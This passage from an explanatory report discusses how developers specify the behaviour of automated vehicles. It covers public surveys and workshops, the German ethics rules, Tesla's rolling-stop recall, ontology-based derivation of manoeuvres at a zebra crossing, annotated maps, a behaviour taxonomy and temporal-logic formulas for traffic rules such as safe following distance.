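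Constraints are also easier to write into a behaviour specification than an analysis of everything that could go wrong in a city. For instance, Koopman and Widen suggest that a car should leave the travel lane whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is near, whatever collision risk the software calculates.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, share the aim but object to the new vocabulary. They argue that established definitions of risk are already broad enough and that "loss" mainly describes the effects of harm. They would define harm as the violation of something people value, including mobility and legality as well as physical wellbeing. Developers then have to balance these values, because a car that drives too cautiously is of little use to its passengers.

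The two approaches lead to different entries in a specification. A constraint holds however much it delays the car, while a value can be traded off against other values. Making room for a fire engine seems to belong with the constraints. Speed beside a row of parked cars belongs with the values, because a car that must never pose any risk to a hidden pedestrian cannot drive down the street at all. The developer still needs a firm upper limit on that speed, but setting it involves a trade-off.

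### Surveys and public workshops

Surveys show how common an attitude is and whether it is changing. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that Americans had become more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains but less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned automated cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), which published the research, reports that the sample represented the US population aged 16 and over, and that households without internet access received a connection or a device. Because the finding is about comfort rather than driving behaviour, an engineer cannot use it to decide how early a car should brake for a pedestrian.

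A survey can measure expectations more closely by describing a particular level of safety. In Britain, DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that only 3.7% of respondents would use an automated vehicle slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver. The share rose to 36.8% for an equally safe vehicle and 56.5% for a slightly safer one. Most respondents therefore wanted a vehicle safer than the legal benchmark. However, they were predicting their choices about a product that few of them can have tried, and they could interpret "slightly safer" in very different ways.

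Workshops give people time to learn and to explain what they mean. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) covers six workshops that DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran with 84 people. They held one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of a city (Leicester), a smaller city with suburbs (Stirling) and a rural area (around Acle in Norfolk). Participants heard from an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed traffic scenarios.

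Before the workshops, 37.9% of 87 respondents considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Afterwards 72.6% of 84 did, and the share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. This endorsement is qualified, because the facilitators had shown participants a graph that placed careful and competent drivers well above the average, and support grew once people understood the phrase that way. Before that, several had called it vague, and one thought that half of all drivers already met it. The Department for Transport also makes clear that the participants were not a representative sample.

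The descriptions of behaviour are more useful to a specification team than the percentages. Participants talked about anticipating hazards, leaving space and staying calm, and rarely mentioned collision rates unprompted. Some urban drivers wanted to add a third word, "considerate", to the benchmark. The groups gave rather different answers when the researchers asked what an automated vehicle should do.

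| Group | Expected of an automated vehicle | Question for the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Urban drivers | Read other drivers' body language; be considerate | Which gestures count, and how should the car respond? |
| Urban non-drivers | Show common sense; explain to passengers what it is doing | In which scenarios would people notice a lack of common sense? |
| Semi-urban non-drivers | Drive more slowly than humans; enter roundabouts without hesitating | How much more slowly, and how large a gap is enough? |
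| Rural drivers | Cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre requires it; avoid frustrating others with too much caution | Which markings, and after how long a wait? |
| Rural non-drivers | Follow the Highway Code very closely; keep to the law unless avoiding an accident | What counts as avoiding an accident? |

The two rural groups would disagree about what a car should do when stuck behind an obstruction on a Norfolk lane. The Highway Code resolves part of the dispute. If the road is clear, it lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle, or a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. The exception doesn't cover a tractor at 12 mph, so the car has to stay behind it, and the drivers following may get angry. Some rural drivers feared that such rigid obedience by automated vehicles would provoke other people into dangerous overtaking.

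Some participants also wanted vehicles that "make no mistakes", while admitting that mixed traffic would always involve some risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) advises developers to state openly what risk remains, so that people do not expect zero risk, which no vehicle can achieve. A specification team can't make zero risk a requirement, but it should record the expectation because it indicates how the public may react to the first serious crash.

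### Passengers who want progress and pedestrians who want caution

Suppose a car approaches the adult who stands ten metres from the marked crossing. If the car brakes from 40 km/h to a halt at 3 m/s² and then accelerates back to 40 km/h at 2 m/s², its passengers lose about 5 seconds, plus however long it waits. They may find this irritating if the adult was only looking at a phone, and more so if it happens at every street corner. The pedestrian loses nothing when the car stops and may be spared a serious injury.

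Passengers can also make their views known more easily than pedestrians can. They pay for the ride, leave ratings and can switch to another company, whereas pedestrians encounter the car without having chosen it. A developer who relies on customer feedback will therefore hear mostly from people who want to arrive sooner. This is a good reason to collect pedestrians' views separately and to let their safety outweigh a few seconds of passengers' time. Pedestrians' wishes should not always prevail, however, because cars that stopped for everyone standing near a kerb would also hold up buses and ambulances.

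### Watching people drive, and listening to those who complain

What people say about driving may differ from what they do. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite interview research in which people described a good driver by reference to their own driving. Instead of relying on such descriptions, researchers can show people filmed or simulated driving and ask them to judge it. For example, they could show the same car braking 40, 30 or 20 m from the same pedestrian and ask when it seems to have braked too late. The answers give a braking distance for that scenario, which workshops seldom do, but viewers are in no danger and may tolerate later braking than a pedestrian would. Some experiments of this kind also ask people which of two conflicting rules should take priority.

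Observing real traffic shows what local people do, such as the gaps they accept at a roundabout. A lane change that seems aggressive in one region may be normal and even necessary in another, so a car tuned to one city could confuse drivers elsewhere. But recordings reveal only empirical expectations. If most drivers on a street exceed the limit, the data show how much they speed, but not whether it is acceptable.

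Complaints and incident reports reveal expectations that nobody thought to ask about. The San Francisco reports made robotaxis' interference with emergency crews hard to ignore. Of the 74 incidents, 11 occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with many emergency calls. Establishing that robotaxis drove worse there would also require knowing how often they met emergency crews in each district. Some people are also less likely to complain than others. A wheelchair user whose path a robotaxi has blocked may not know whom to tell, whereas a fire department can log every incident.

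### The German Ethics Commission

Governments can also ask a small group to reason about what people ought to expect. The German transport minister appointed such a group in 2016, and TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* describes its fourteen members as philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates who deliberated for ten months. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Several bear directly on behaviour:

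- The protection of human life comes first, and a vehicle must accept damage to property if this prevents injury to people.
- Vehicles should drive defensively and with anticipation, and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.
- If an accident is unavoidable, the system may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.
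- It must always be clear whether the human or the computer is driving.

The third rule received much of the public attention, and the EU approval regulation now contains a similar ban. The second applies on every street and is much harder to use, because "defensively" could describe driving past a school at 20 km/h and perhaps also at 30. The first rule seems simple, but it assumes that the car can tell an empty parked vehicle from one with a child in the back seat. Although the fourth covers unavoidable accidents, its reasoning also supports putting a pedestrian's safety above a passenger's hurry.

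Unlike a survey, a commission can give reasons for its rules and keep them consistent. But fourteen people appointed by a minister may not share the expectations of people who walk, cycle or drive a bus.

### Common habits and the rolling-stop recall

Many drivers in the United States slow down at a stop sign, see that the road is clear and roll through. Other drivers expect this in the sense that they predict it, though few would say people ought to do it. Tesla's rolling-stop function copied the habit in software that a human had to supervise. Developers of fully automated vehicles must also choose whether to copy it.

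Tesla released the function on 20 October 2020 to owners who were testing the software. Besides the conditions on speed, visibility and nearby road users, it required every road at the intersection to have a limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely. According to NHTSA's recall file, Tesla met with the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January, fifteen months after the release, to disable the function through a software update.

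Elon Musk denied that there had been any safety issue, saying the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, 2022). There is some physical support for this defence, because even at the function's top speed of 9 km/h, a car braking at 3 m/s² stops in about a metre, ignoring reaction time.

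The argument fails if the system overlooks somebody. In CBS News' *Tesla Recall*, Koopman notes that all-way stop signs often protect intersections used by children, and asks what happens if the software decides that a child crossing the street is not "relevant". A complete stop gives the system more time to detect the child and the child more time to react to the car. The function relied on its own perception to decide when to skip the complete stop, so this protection was missing when perception had failed.

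The association of state highway safety offices knew of no state in which a rolling stop was legal. NHTSA stated that defects posing an unreasonable risk include "intentional design choices that are unsafe", so Tesla could not defend rolling stops by showing that the software worked as designed. Koopman and Widen argue that people would probably still see an unreasonable risk in a product that automatically breaks traffic law, even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall.

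A larger recall followed in February 2023. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) describes problems around intersections and with speed limits. This time NHTSA based its finding of unreasonable risk on "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). After this, American developers can hardly assume that a violation is harmless because many people commit it.

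Some unlawful habits have better reasons. In a survey of Montreal cyclists that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite, only 0.6% consistently chose lawful behaviour, and the others mostly said that breaking the rule was safer or made them visible to drivers. Californian regulations also allow for safety, requiring automated vehicles to follow the traffic code except when a departure is necessary to protect someone. A sensible test is whether the departure protects someone or merely saves time. Crossing a line to let an ambulance through passes this test, but rolling through a stop sign does not. The specification should also name the permitted departures and their conditions in advance, because a general permission to break rules "when safe" would have allowed the rolling stop.

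### Who should decide what good driving is

Tesla and the owners who switched on the rolling stop decided how much protection a pedestrian at the intersection would get, and the pedestrian had no say. Cases like this support the view that elected bodies should define good driving. Nick Reed and colleagues argued for such democratic decisions in 2021. Reed later co-wrote the British workshop report. The workshop participants also wanted the government to set the standard, and they did not trust manufacturers to assess themselves. Of the 84 people who answered the final survey, 35 said they would trust independent certification or audits most as proof of safety.

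The opposing view is that developers must make and justify these decisions, because nobody else can do it in enough detail. A parliament that tried would face the same problem as with a fixed speed limit at crossings, since no single figure fits every street. Developers also have the test data and can correct a mistake within weeks.

Public consultation can still miss the expectations of some road users. When the British government asked for evidence on its safety principles, it received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists nine insurers and seven vehicle or technology developers among these organisations, but no disability groups or local representative groups. A developer who followed the majority opinion of the respondents would still not know what a blind pedestrian needs at a crossing.

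Dividing the decisions seems more workable than either view alone. How much risk one group may impose on another, and which laws a vehicle may break in an emergency, are political questions. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, likewise treat acceptable risk as something society has to negotiate. Within those limits, the developer can choose the braking point or the gap at a roundabout, and should publish the reasons so that a regulator can overrule the choice before a crash. For the pedestrian near the crossing, the record would state whom the team asked, what passengers and pedestrians each wanted, and why the team did not follow one group's preference.

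## Deriving required manoeuvres from a traffic rule, step by step

Documents that record the law and people's expectations contradict each other in places and seldom mention manoeuvres. Salem and colleagues developed the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, a procedure for deriving target behaviour from such documents. "Semantic" refers to the meaning of terms such as "intends to cross", which a development team has to settle before anybody programs the car.

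The team first chooses and analyses its sources. It then builds a formal model of the road and the required behaviour, writes rules that link facts about a scene to manoeuvres, and checks the result. If the check reveals a problem, the team returns to the step that caused it. It rewrites contradictory rules, adds missing concepts to the model, or starts again from the documents if a source was misread or missing.

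### A legal opinion on the crossing

Some sources state how people should behave, and others explain how to interpret those statements. For the pedestrian crossing, Salem and colleagues used section 26 of the German road traffic regulation and its official administrative guideline, and took their method of interpretation from two textbooks on legal reasoning.

*Merkblatt zur Benutzung von Zebrastreifen* (Verkehrsplanungsamt Nürnberg, 2008), a city leaflet on zebra crossings, reprints the section. The section's first paragraph sets out the duties towards people who want to cross and gives wheelchair users the same priority as pedestrians. The second forbids driving onto the crossing in congested traffic if the vehicle would have to wait on it, and the third forbids overtaking there.

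German lawyers traditionally write an opinion on a case in four steps. Salem and colleagues treated the traffic scenario as the case:

1. The premise asks a neutral question. Lawyers usually ask one that they can answer with yes or no, but the team wanted to find the facts that determine correct behaviour. It therefore asked openly which duties section 26 places on the driver in the two scenarios, with the pedestrian beside the markings and with the pedestrian nearer to the car.
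2. The definition sets out the conditions for the duty and explains each one. There must be a pedestrian crossing, and a pedestrian must foreseeably intend to use it. According to the guideline, a valid crossing needs sign 293, the zebra markings on the road. Sign 350, the blue sign at the roadside, additionally indicates the crossing.
3. The subsumption compares the scenario with these conditions. Both signs are present, so there is a crossing. The pedestrian is near it, and the team assumes that being near shows an intention to cross. The car is near it too, so it must stop.
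4. The result answers the question. The driver has to let the pedestrian cross, and must therefore approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

The third step is a syllogism. If certain conditions create a duty and those conditions hold here, the duty applies. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding whether a condition holds. Salem and colleagues recorded two assumptions on which their answer depends. The first is that the street lies in a built-up area, since crossings in Germany are valid only there. The second is that a pedestrian's position shows their intention, which the researchers expected to have to revisit in any larger application.

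They also warn that the established methods of legal interpretation have limits when applied to terms the law leaves undefined. German legal scholars do not generally accept that the law can be formalised. The team therefore claims only that its procedure lets people trace and challenge the assumptions if the car behaves unlawfully, not that it guarantees lawful behaviour.

### Two ontologies and a grid of zones

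The opinion is in ordinary German, so the next task is to put its content into a form that software can process. One such form is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in some part of the world and the relations between them. Even trivial knowledge has to go into such a model, as Salem, Haber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*, an earlier German version of the method. A program can conclude that a car in a lane is also on the road only if someone has written down that lanes belong to roads and added a rule for drawing that conclusion.

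The 2024 version uses two ontologies. The first describes the operational domain in five layers: the road itself, permanent infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, movable objects such as cars and pedestrians, and the environment, including the weather. This ontology separates an object's characteristics from the numbers that quantify them, so a team can start with a description in words and add the numbers later. For example, a lane can have the characteristic "width changes linearly", with the start and end widths as parameters.

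The second ontology describes the required behaviour. It contains the possible manoeuvres, the facts that determine which of them apply, the car's mission (here, to follow the road) and the sources. A manoeuvre can refer to a paragraph of the traffic code, so an engineer can look up why the specification requires it.

A grid of twelve zones connects the two. It moves with the car, so "two zones ahead" always means the same position relative to the car. The table shows where things are in both versions of the crossing, assuming the pedestrian comes from the right.

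| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two zones ahead | | Crossing markings | Pedestrian beside the markings |
| One zone ahead | | | Pedestrian between car and crossing |
| Level with the car | | Ego vehicle | |
| One zone behind | | | |

The 2022 version instead used zones fixed to the junction: one where the car slows down, one where it stops, the crossing, and the area from which pedestrians step onto it. These zones fit the place better, but someone has to define them again for each new junction. The moving grid is meant to suit many scenarios, and developers refine it until it does. It contains no distances, so the size of a zone depends on whoever places the objects in it.

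### Four rules from the signs to a stop

The team then writes rules that derive a manoeuvre from the objects in the zones. Salem and colleagues wrote theirs in the Semantic Web Rule Language, a notation for if-then rules that works with ontologies. In plain words, the published rules are as follows.

| If | Then | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The zebra markings are two zones ahead of the car | The fact "sign 293 captured" applies (a similar rule covers sign 350) | Contents of the scene |
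| Both signs are captured and the car is near the crossing | A valid crossing is present | Administrative guideline; assumption of a built-up area |
| A valid crossing is present and a pedestrian is near it | The pedestrian intends to cross | Assumption about the pedestrian |
| The pedestrian intends to cross | The car keeps its lane and stops | Section 26, first paragraph |

A program called a reasoner applies the rules to the scene until it can derive nothing new. It treats anything the team has not modelled as unknown rather than false. If nobody has entered a pedestrian, the reasoner does not infer that the street is empty. Salem and colleagues think this suits their purpose because developers can never list everything that might matter on a real street.

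The rules are a simplified extract, and comparing them with section 26 shows how easily a condition can change when the law is translated into rules. The guideline requires only the markings, but the second rule also requires the blue sign. If the sign were missing, the crossing would not count as valid under that rule, and the rules would not require the car to stop. The second rule also makes a crossing's validity depend on the car's position, which the law does not.

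The four rules omit the "moderate speed" in the legal result, and the available manoeuvres do not include a slow approach. The rules also mention only pedestrians, so unless the ontology counts wheelchair users as pedestrians, no rule requires the car to stop for them, although section 26 gives them the same priority. None of these differences matters in the team's two scenarios, which is probably why they remained, but in a real specification each could lead to an injury.

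### Consistent rules that lead to a collision

The reasoner also checks whether the specification is consistent. If one rule required the car to stop and another required it to drive on in the same scene, and the ontology declared the two manoeuvres incompatible, the reasoner would report a contradiction. It found no contradictions at the crossing. Consistent rules can still be wrong, so experts have to compare the resulting manoeuvre with the sources for every scenario.

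With the pedestrian beside the markings, all four rules applied in turn and, as expected, the only permitted manoeuvre was to keep the lane and stop. Salem and colleagues then moved the pedestrian to the pavement between the car and the crossing. This was outside the zone beside the markings, so the fact "pedestrian near crossing" did not apply. Without it, the third rule could not establish an intention to cross, and the fourth could not require a stop. The remaining manoeuvre was to keep the lane at the desired speed, and the car hit the pedestrian as they crossed.

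Yet the written legal opinion required the driver to stop in both scenarios. It described each pedestrian as "near the pedestrian crossing", which is reasonable for someone a few metres away. In the grid, however, "near" meant only the zone beside the markings. So the error arose in translating the lawyers' everyday wording into the narrower grid categories used in the engineers' rules.

The 2022 version of the method failed in a different way. Salem and colleagues wrote its rules for a crossing in full view, then applied them to one where a parked car hid the area from which pedestrians step out. Neither the ontology nor the rules covered hidden areas. The reasoner could not detect this omission because it checks only for contradictions in what people have modelled. Finding it required experts to go through the scenario.

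### A repair that makes the car stop too often

To repair the rules, Salem and colleagues removed the condition on the pedestrian's position. Any pedestrian in the scene now counts as intending to cross, and the car stops in both scenarios. They consider the change legally sensible, because German courts have sometimes allowed pedestrians to cross without keeping to the markings.

The drawback is that the car stops for everyone on the pavement close to a crossing. At a crossing beside a bus stop, it might wait until the bus has picked everyone up. The drivers behind would be annoyed, and some might overtake, which the same section forbids because it endangers people on the crossing.

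The repair also does not specify where the car should stop, a point that Salem and colleagues do not discuss. Their model describes the stop as yielding "at the pedestrian crossing", which is the right place for a pedestrian beside the markings. If the pedestrian crosses ten metres nearer to the car, a car that stops at the markings will already have driven through the pedestrian's path. The rule should require the car to stop before that path.

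As a next step, Salem and colleagues suggest adding the pedestrian's posture to the scenario description. Court decisions could help to choose such details. JUSLINE's *RS Lvwg 2018/12/10 VGW-031/022/12788/2018* (2018), from an online collection of Austrian law, summarises a ruling on when a pedestrian recognisably wants to use a crossing. The court considered it enough that the person walks straight towards the crossing and stops directly in front of it, even without making eye contact, perhaps because they are looking at a phone. An engineer can write both movements into a rule, which would then exclude most of the people at the bus stop.

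In another Austrian decision on JUSLINE, the court held that drivers in doubt should generally assume that a pedestrian intends to cross, and that they must also watch the area beside the crossing. This would support a cautious rule for the pedestrian who stands a few metres away. Neither decision binds German courts, so a team working in Germany would need to look for equivalents there.

A different repair would leave section 26 unchanged and add another source. The legal question concerned only this section, so the analysis left out the driver's other duties. Section 1 of the same regulation (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)*, 2013) requires constant caution of everyone in traffic, whether or not there is a crossing nearby. A rule based on it could require the car to slow down for a pedestrian who might step out and to brake if the person does. The car would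 then avoid the collision without treating everyone on the pavement as having priority. This seems better because giving way to a person with priority and not running someone over are separate duties, and a driver owes the second to every pedestrian.

### The value of a recorded assumption

The failure supports Salem and colleagues' advice to record assumptions. After the collision, they could find the one that linked position to intention and change the rule that used it. If a developer had translated section 26 directly into a formula, the same assumption would have been inside the formula with nothing to mark it as a choice. (Some researchers do translate traffic rules directly, for example into temporal logic, which can express the order and timing of events.)

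The argument is convincing, but the example also shows that the record has to cover more than the lawyers' assumptions. The team had written down that a pedestrian near the crossing intends to cross. Their decision that "near" meant one particular zone was also an assumption, and it was the one that failed. A useful record would therefore include how the engineers represented each term and an example just outside its limits. For "near", that might be a pedestrian one zone closer to the car, which is the case that caused the collision.

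The example is weaker as evidence that the method finds unexpected errors. Salem and colleagues chose both scenarios themselves, and a careful reviewer with a sketch of the street might have found the same gap without any ontology. They did not compare their method with a simpler one or measure how much work it saves. They report that lawyers found it easier to discuss a graph of the facts, with arrows from each fact to its consequences, than the code. For systems engineers, they converted the specification into sequence diagrams, which show messages between the car and the objects around it. These fit well with other engineering documents but do not show which fact causes which.

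### What the worked example leaves out

Salem and colleagues assessed the method against their own nine requirements and found that it met five. For example, the specification starts from people's needs, is consistent and does not presuppose a particular technology. The other four requirements remain open or only partly met. The team did not test how well the specification adapts when needs change, compared manoeuvres only in words, did not derive the abilities the car would need, and specified behaviour only at the functional level, without speeds or distances.

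The analysis also covers only one section of the traffic regulation and its guideline, for two scenarios in one country. Salem and colleagues leave court cases and the recommendations of the German ethics commission for later work, so the example does not yet test whether the method can handle societal expectations. A rule such as "drive defensively" may well be harder to break down into facts than section 26, which at least mentions a crossing and a pedestrian.

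Developers also had to enter every object in every scenario by hand. The reasoner cannot detect when someone has put the pedestrian in the wrong zone, and it produces redundant conclusions that a person has to sort out. Salem and colleagues suggest generating the entries automatically from scenario descriptions that industry tools can already process. They correctly point out that other model-based methods also take a lot of work, but this does not help a team with thousands of scenarios.

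### The Phenomenon-Signal Model

The idea of linking facts to manoeuvres comes from an earlier model, presented in *Phenomenon-Signal Model* (Beck, Salem and colleagues, 2022). The model traces how information about the surroundings leads to an action, and it can also show which abilities a car needs. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on the German version of the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis.

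In the model, the car's measurements establish indicators, which are observable properties such as an object's position or direction of movement. If all the indicators that define a fact are present, the car can recognise the fact, and a rule can then require an action. Similarly, a thermometer measures how far a liquid has expanded, and people take the expansion as an indicator of temperature.

Getting from indicators to a fact requires prior knowledge. Only someone who knows the rules understands that a yellow traffic light means the right of way is about to end. Beck and colleagues call information with such a meaning a signal. In their notation, *?s* is a pattern *s* that the car has captured, *!s* is the corresponding fact, and the signal *?⁻¹s !s* represents the stored knowledge. When the car combines the pattern with the signal, *?s* and *?⁻¹s* cancel out and *!s* remains, so the car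 has recognised the fact. If the car lacks the signal, it has captured the pattern but cannot act on it.

In the example, a car and a cyclist approach the same pedestrian crossing, each passing through a far zone and then a near zone. From its far zone, the car can detect the cyclist in the cyclist's far zone. It can detect anything on the crossing from either of its zones, but it can never detect anything in the cyclist's near zone. Other rules describe how the two move from zone to zone and state that objects in the same zone collide. The procedure builds a graph by starting with the initial positions, applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the results as new points, and repeating until no rule applies.

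In the finished graph, some paths lead to braking and others to a collision. Every path to braking includes a detection and a recognised fact, while the paths to a collision include neither. An engineer can infer that the car must be able to detect a cyclist on the crossing and recognise the situation. If the developer wanted to avoid having to recognise facts, they would need to add a rule to the graph that leads directly from detection to braking.

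However, the paths do not directly represent time. The car may detect the cyclist from the zone just before the crossing and begin to brake, but the graph does not show whether it can stop in time. The graph also cannot show whether the rules match the law. Beck and colleagues took the rule to stop for the cyclist from the German traffic regulation, "somewhat simplified". But according to the Bavarian municipality of Oberschleißheim, section 26 gives priority at zebra crossings only to pedestrians and wheelchair users, not to people riding bicycles. The car must still avoid hitting the cyclist, but for a different legal reason.

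The four-step legal opinion would probably have exposed this mistake, because the definition lists who has priority. In 2024, Salem and colleagues criticised the older model for giving no guidance on how to derive its facts and rules from people's needs. The two methods therefore complement each other. The legal analysis supplies rules, and the graph shows what the car has to detect. The 2022 version of the analysis included a plan to combine them, but the 2024 version still left deriving the necessary abilities to future work.

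### Maps with behavioural limits

Modelling each scenario by hand also repeats work, because many duties depend on the place, not on who is there. Lippert, Glatzki and Winner (2022), in *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving*, store such duties in a map. They divide the road network into sections, usually pieces of a single lane, within which the legal limits on behaviour do not change. Each section has separate entries for each direction of travel, because an overtaking car may have to use the oncoming lane.

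Four attributes describe the limits. Speed specifies the maximum and any minimum. Boundary specifies whether a car may enter the section from behind or leave it sideways, and under what conditions. Reservation specifies which road users have priority and where they come from. Overtake specifies whether overtaking is allowed. Lippert and Winner, in *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles*, give the entries for a right turn at a stop sign in the German city of Darmstadt. The table shows them alongside an illustrative entry for the German zebra crossing.

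| Attribute | Right turn in Darmstadt | Zebra crossing (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 30 km/h | At most 50 km/h, and moderate if someone wants to cross |
| Boundary | Stop before entering; no crossing of the side boundaries | Enter only if the car will not have to wait on the crossing |
| Reservation | Motor vehicles and cyclists from two other roads have priority | Pedestrians and wheelchair users from both pavements have priority |
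| Overtake | Allowed | Forbidden |

The zebra crossing entry includes the bans on waiting and overtaking that the four rules left out, because the mapmaker has to fill in every attribute. Engineers can also join the sections along a route to get a sequence of requirements. On the route in Darmstadt, the car passes through four sections, and only the one with the turn requires it to stop, give way and show the other road users there that it is giving way.

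The map does not require the car to stop for a pedestrian who enters the lane between the car and the crossing, because the car has priority in that ordinary piece of lane. Lippert and colleagues left this case out deliberately. Their map covers only local traffic rules, and they treat collision avoidance as a global rule that applies everywhere and needs a separate specification. They also exclude poor visibility and slippery roads. Salem and colleagues object that the descriptions omit the behaviour of other road users. Separating local from global rules is reasonable as long as somebody writes the global ones, but a team that mistook the map for a complete specification would repeat the collision at the crossing.

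The difficulty of a place depends on its layout as well as its legal limits. Two junctions with the same priority rule can have roads that meet at different angles, and a wall may hide approaching cyclists at one of them. Lippert and Winner therefore add the shape and position of the relevant areas, the speed limits for everyone involved and anything that blocks the view. They can then compare a route's requirements with the abilities the car has demonstrated in tests, and choose a route it can manage. If tests have not yet shown that the car can turn left across fast traffic, for example, the route planner can avoid such turns.

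The annotated map can also provide test criteria. Glatzki (2023) derived such criteria from it in *Methodology for Specifying and Testing Traffic Rule Compliance for Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from a project with the car supplier Continental, and applied them to a prototype vehicle.

### A common vocabulary for behaviour

Each of these research groups uses its own terms. One group's "stop" might include the slow approach beforehand, while another's begins when a driver would press the brake. This matters when a developer gives a specification to a test laboratory or approval authority that did not help write it.

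In January 2025, the British standards body BSI published a specification for this purpose, *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications* (BSI Flex 1891). It sets requirements for a hierarchical classification of the behaviours of both the ADS and other road users. The main classes are signalling, positioning and manoeuvres, each with subclasses. The specification also relates behaviours to the ODD and to scenarios. At the crossing, stopping would presumably count as a manoeuvre, where the car stands in its lane as positioning, and any light that shows the pedestrian it is giving way as signalling.

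The classification also provides a structure for describing which behaviours an ADS can perform. BSI intends it for developers, test houses and approval agencies, who could use it to check that a requirement, a claimed ability and a test all concern the same behaviour. It also covers other road users, so a team could go through their possible behaviours, such as a pedestrian crossing away from the markings, and check whether its rules deal with each. How the car should respond to that pedestrian would still depend on the law and on the team's assumptions about the pedestrian.

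## Writing traffic rules in formal logic

The ontology rules for the German crossing connect one scene with one manoeuvre, but many traffic duties depend on the order and timing of events. For example, a driver must stop before passing a stop line and should restore a safe gap soon after another car cuts in. Engineers write such duties in temporal logic, a notation for stating when things are true.

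When a rule is written in formal logic, a program can check it against a recorded drive, thousands of simulated drives, or a path that the car is still planning, and it gives the same result for the same behaviour every time. People could not do this by hand for 100,000 variants of a crossing scenario. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) adds that investigators could check a vehicle's data recorder against the rules after a crash, and that engineers would know what they have to build.

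### "Always", "until" and "within three seconds"

Temporal logic starts from simple statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "a pedestrian is waiting" or "the car is on the crossing". A recording of a drive then becomes a table with one row per moment and one column per statement. Ordinary logic combines the entries within a row using "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Temporal logic adds operators that refer to earlier or later rows.

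| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G (always) | True now and at every later moment | The car never reverses on the motorway |
| F (eventually) | True now or at some later moment | The car reaches the end of the slip road |
| U (until) | One statement stays true until another becomes true | The car stays off the crossing until the pedestrian has left its lane |
| O (once) | True now or at some earlier moment | The car has stood still at the stop line |
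| F[0, 3 s] (within 3 seconds) | True at some moment in the next three seconds | The car restores a safe gap within three seconds |

The basic version, linear temporal logic, can express order but not duration. Metric temporal logic adds time limits like the one in the last row. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that signal temporal logic works with measured quantities and can also give the degree to which a car keeps or breaks a rule. If the rule requires a gap of 49 m and the car leaves 40 m, the result shows that the car broke the rule by 9 m.

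The operators have exact meanings that can differ from everyday use. The standard "until" requires the second event to happen. If a car must wait until the person at the kerb crosses, but that person is only reading a phone and never does, the car breaks the rule even if it waits for the whole recording. A weaker "until" drops this requirement, and the engineer has to know which of the two matches the law.

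In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote the German stop sign rule like this (slightly simplified):

G ( passes stop line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬ traffic light → O ( G[0, 3 s] ( stop line in front ∧ standing still ) ) )

In words, before a car passes a stop sign's stop line at a junction that no working traffic light controls, it must have stood still in front of that line for three seconds. "In front" means less than 1 m away, and "standing still" means moving no faster than 0.1 m/s. The researchers chose all three numbers. A driver who stops for two seconds, two metres before the line, and then drives on breaks this rule, although many people would say that the driver stopped.

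### The safe distance in full

German law requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can generally stop safely even if it brakes suddenly, according to the translation in *SanDRA* (2025). As a formula, the rule says that always, if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, the gap is at least *d*:

G ( vehicle ahead in same lane → gap ≥ d )

d = v_r·t + v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f)

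- *v_r* is the speed of the rear car and *v_f* the speed of the front car, in metres per second.
- *t* is the reaction time of the rear car, in seconds.
- *a_r* and *a_f* are the decelerations of the rear and front cars when they brake as hard as they can, in m/s², both written as positive numbers.

The rear car travels *v_r·t* before it begins to brake and *v_r²/(2a_r)* while braking. The front car travels *v_f²/(2a_f)* while braking, which gives the rear car that much more room to stop. If the gap is exactly *d*, the cars stop bumper to bumper, so researchers usually require slightly more.

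The table gives the result for two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Reaction time | Braking of rear car | Braking of front car | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | same as front car | same as rear car | 9 m |
| 1 s | same as front car | same as rear car | 30 m |
| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 11 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 49 m |
| 1 s, with half the grip | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 68 m |

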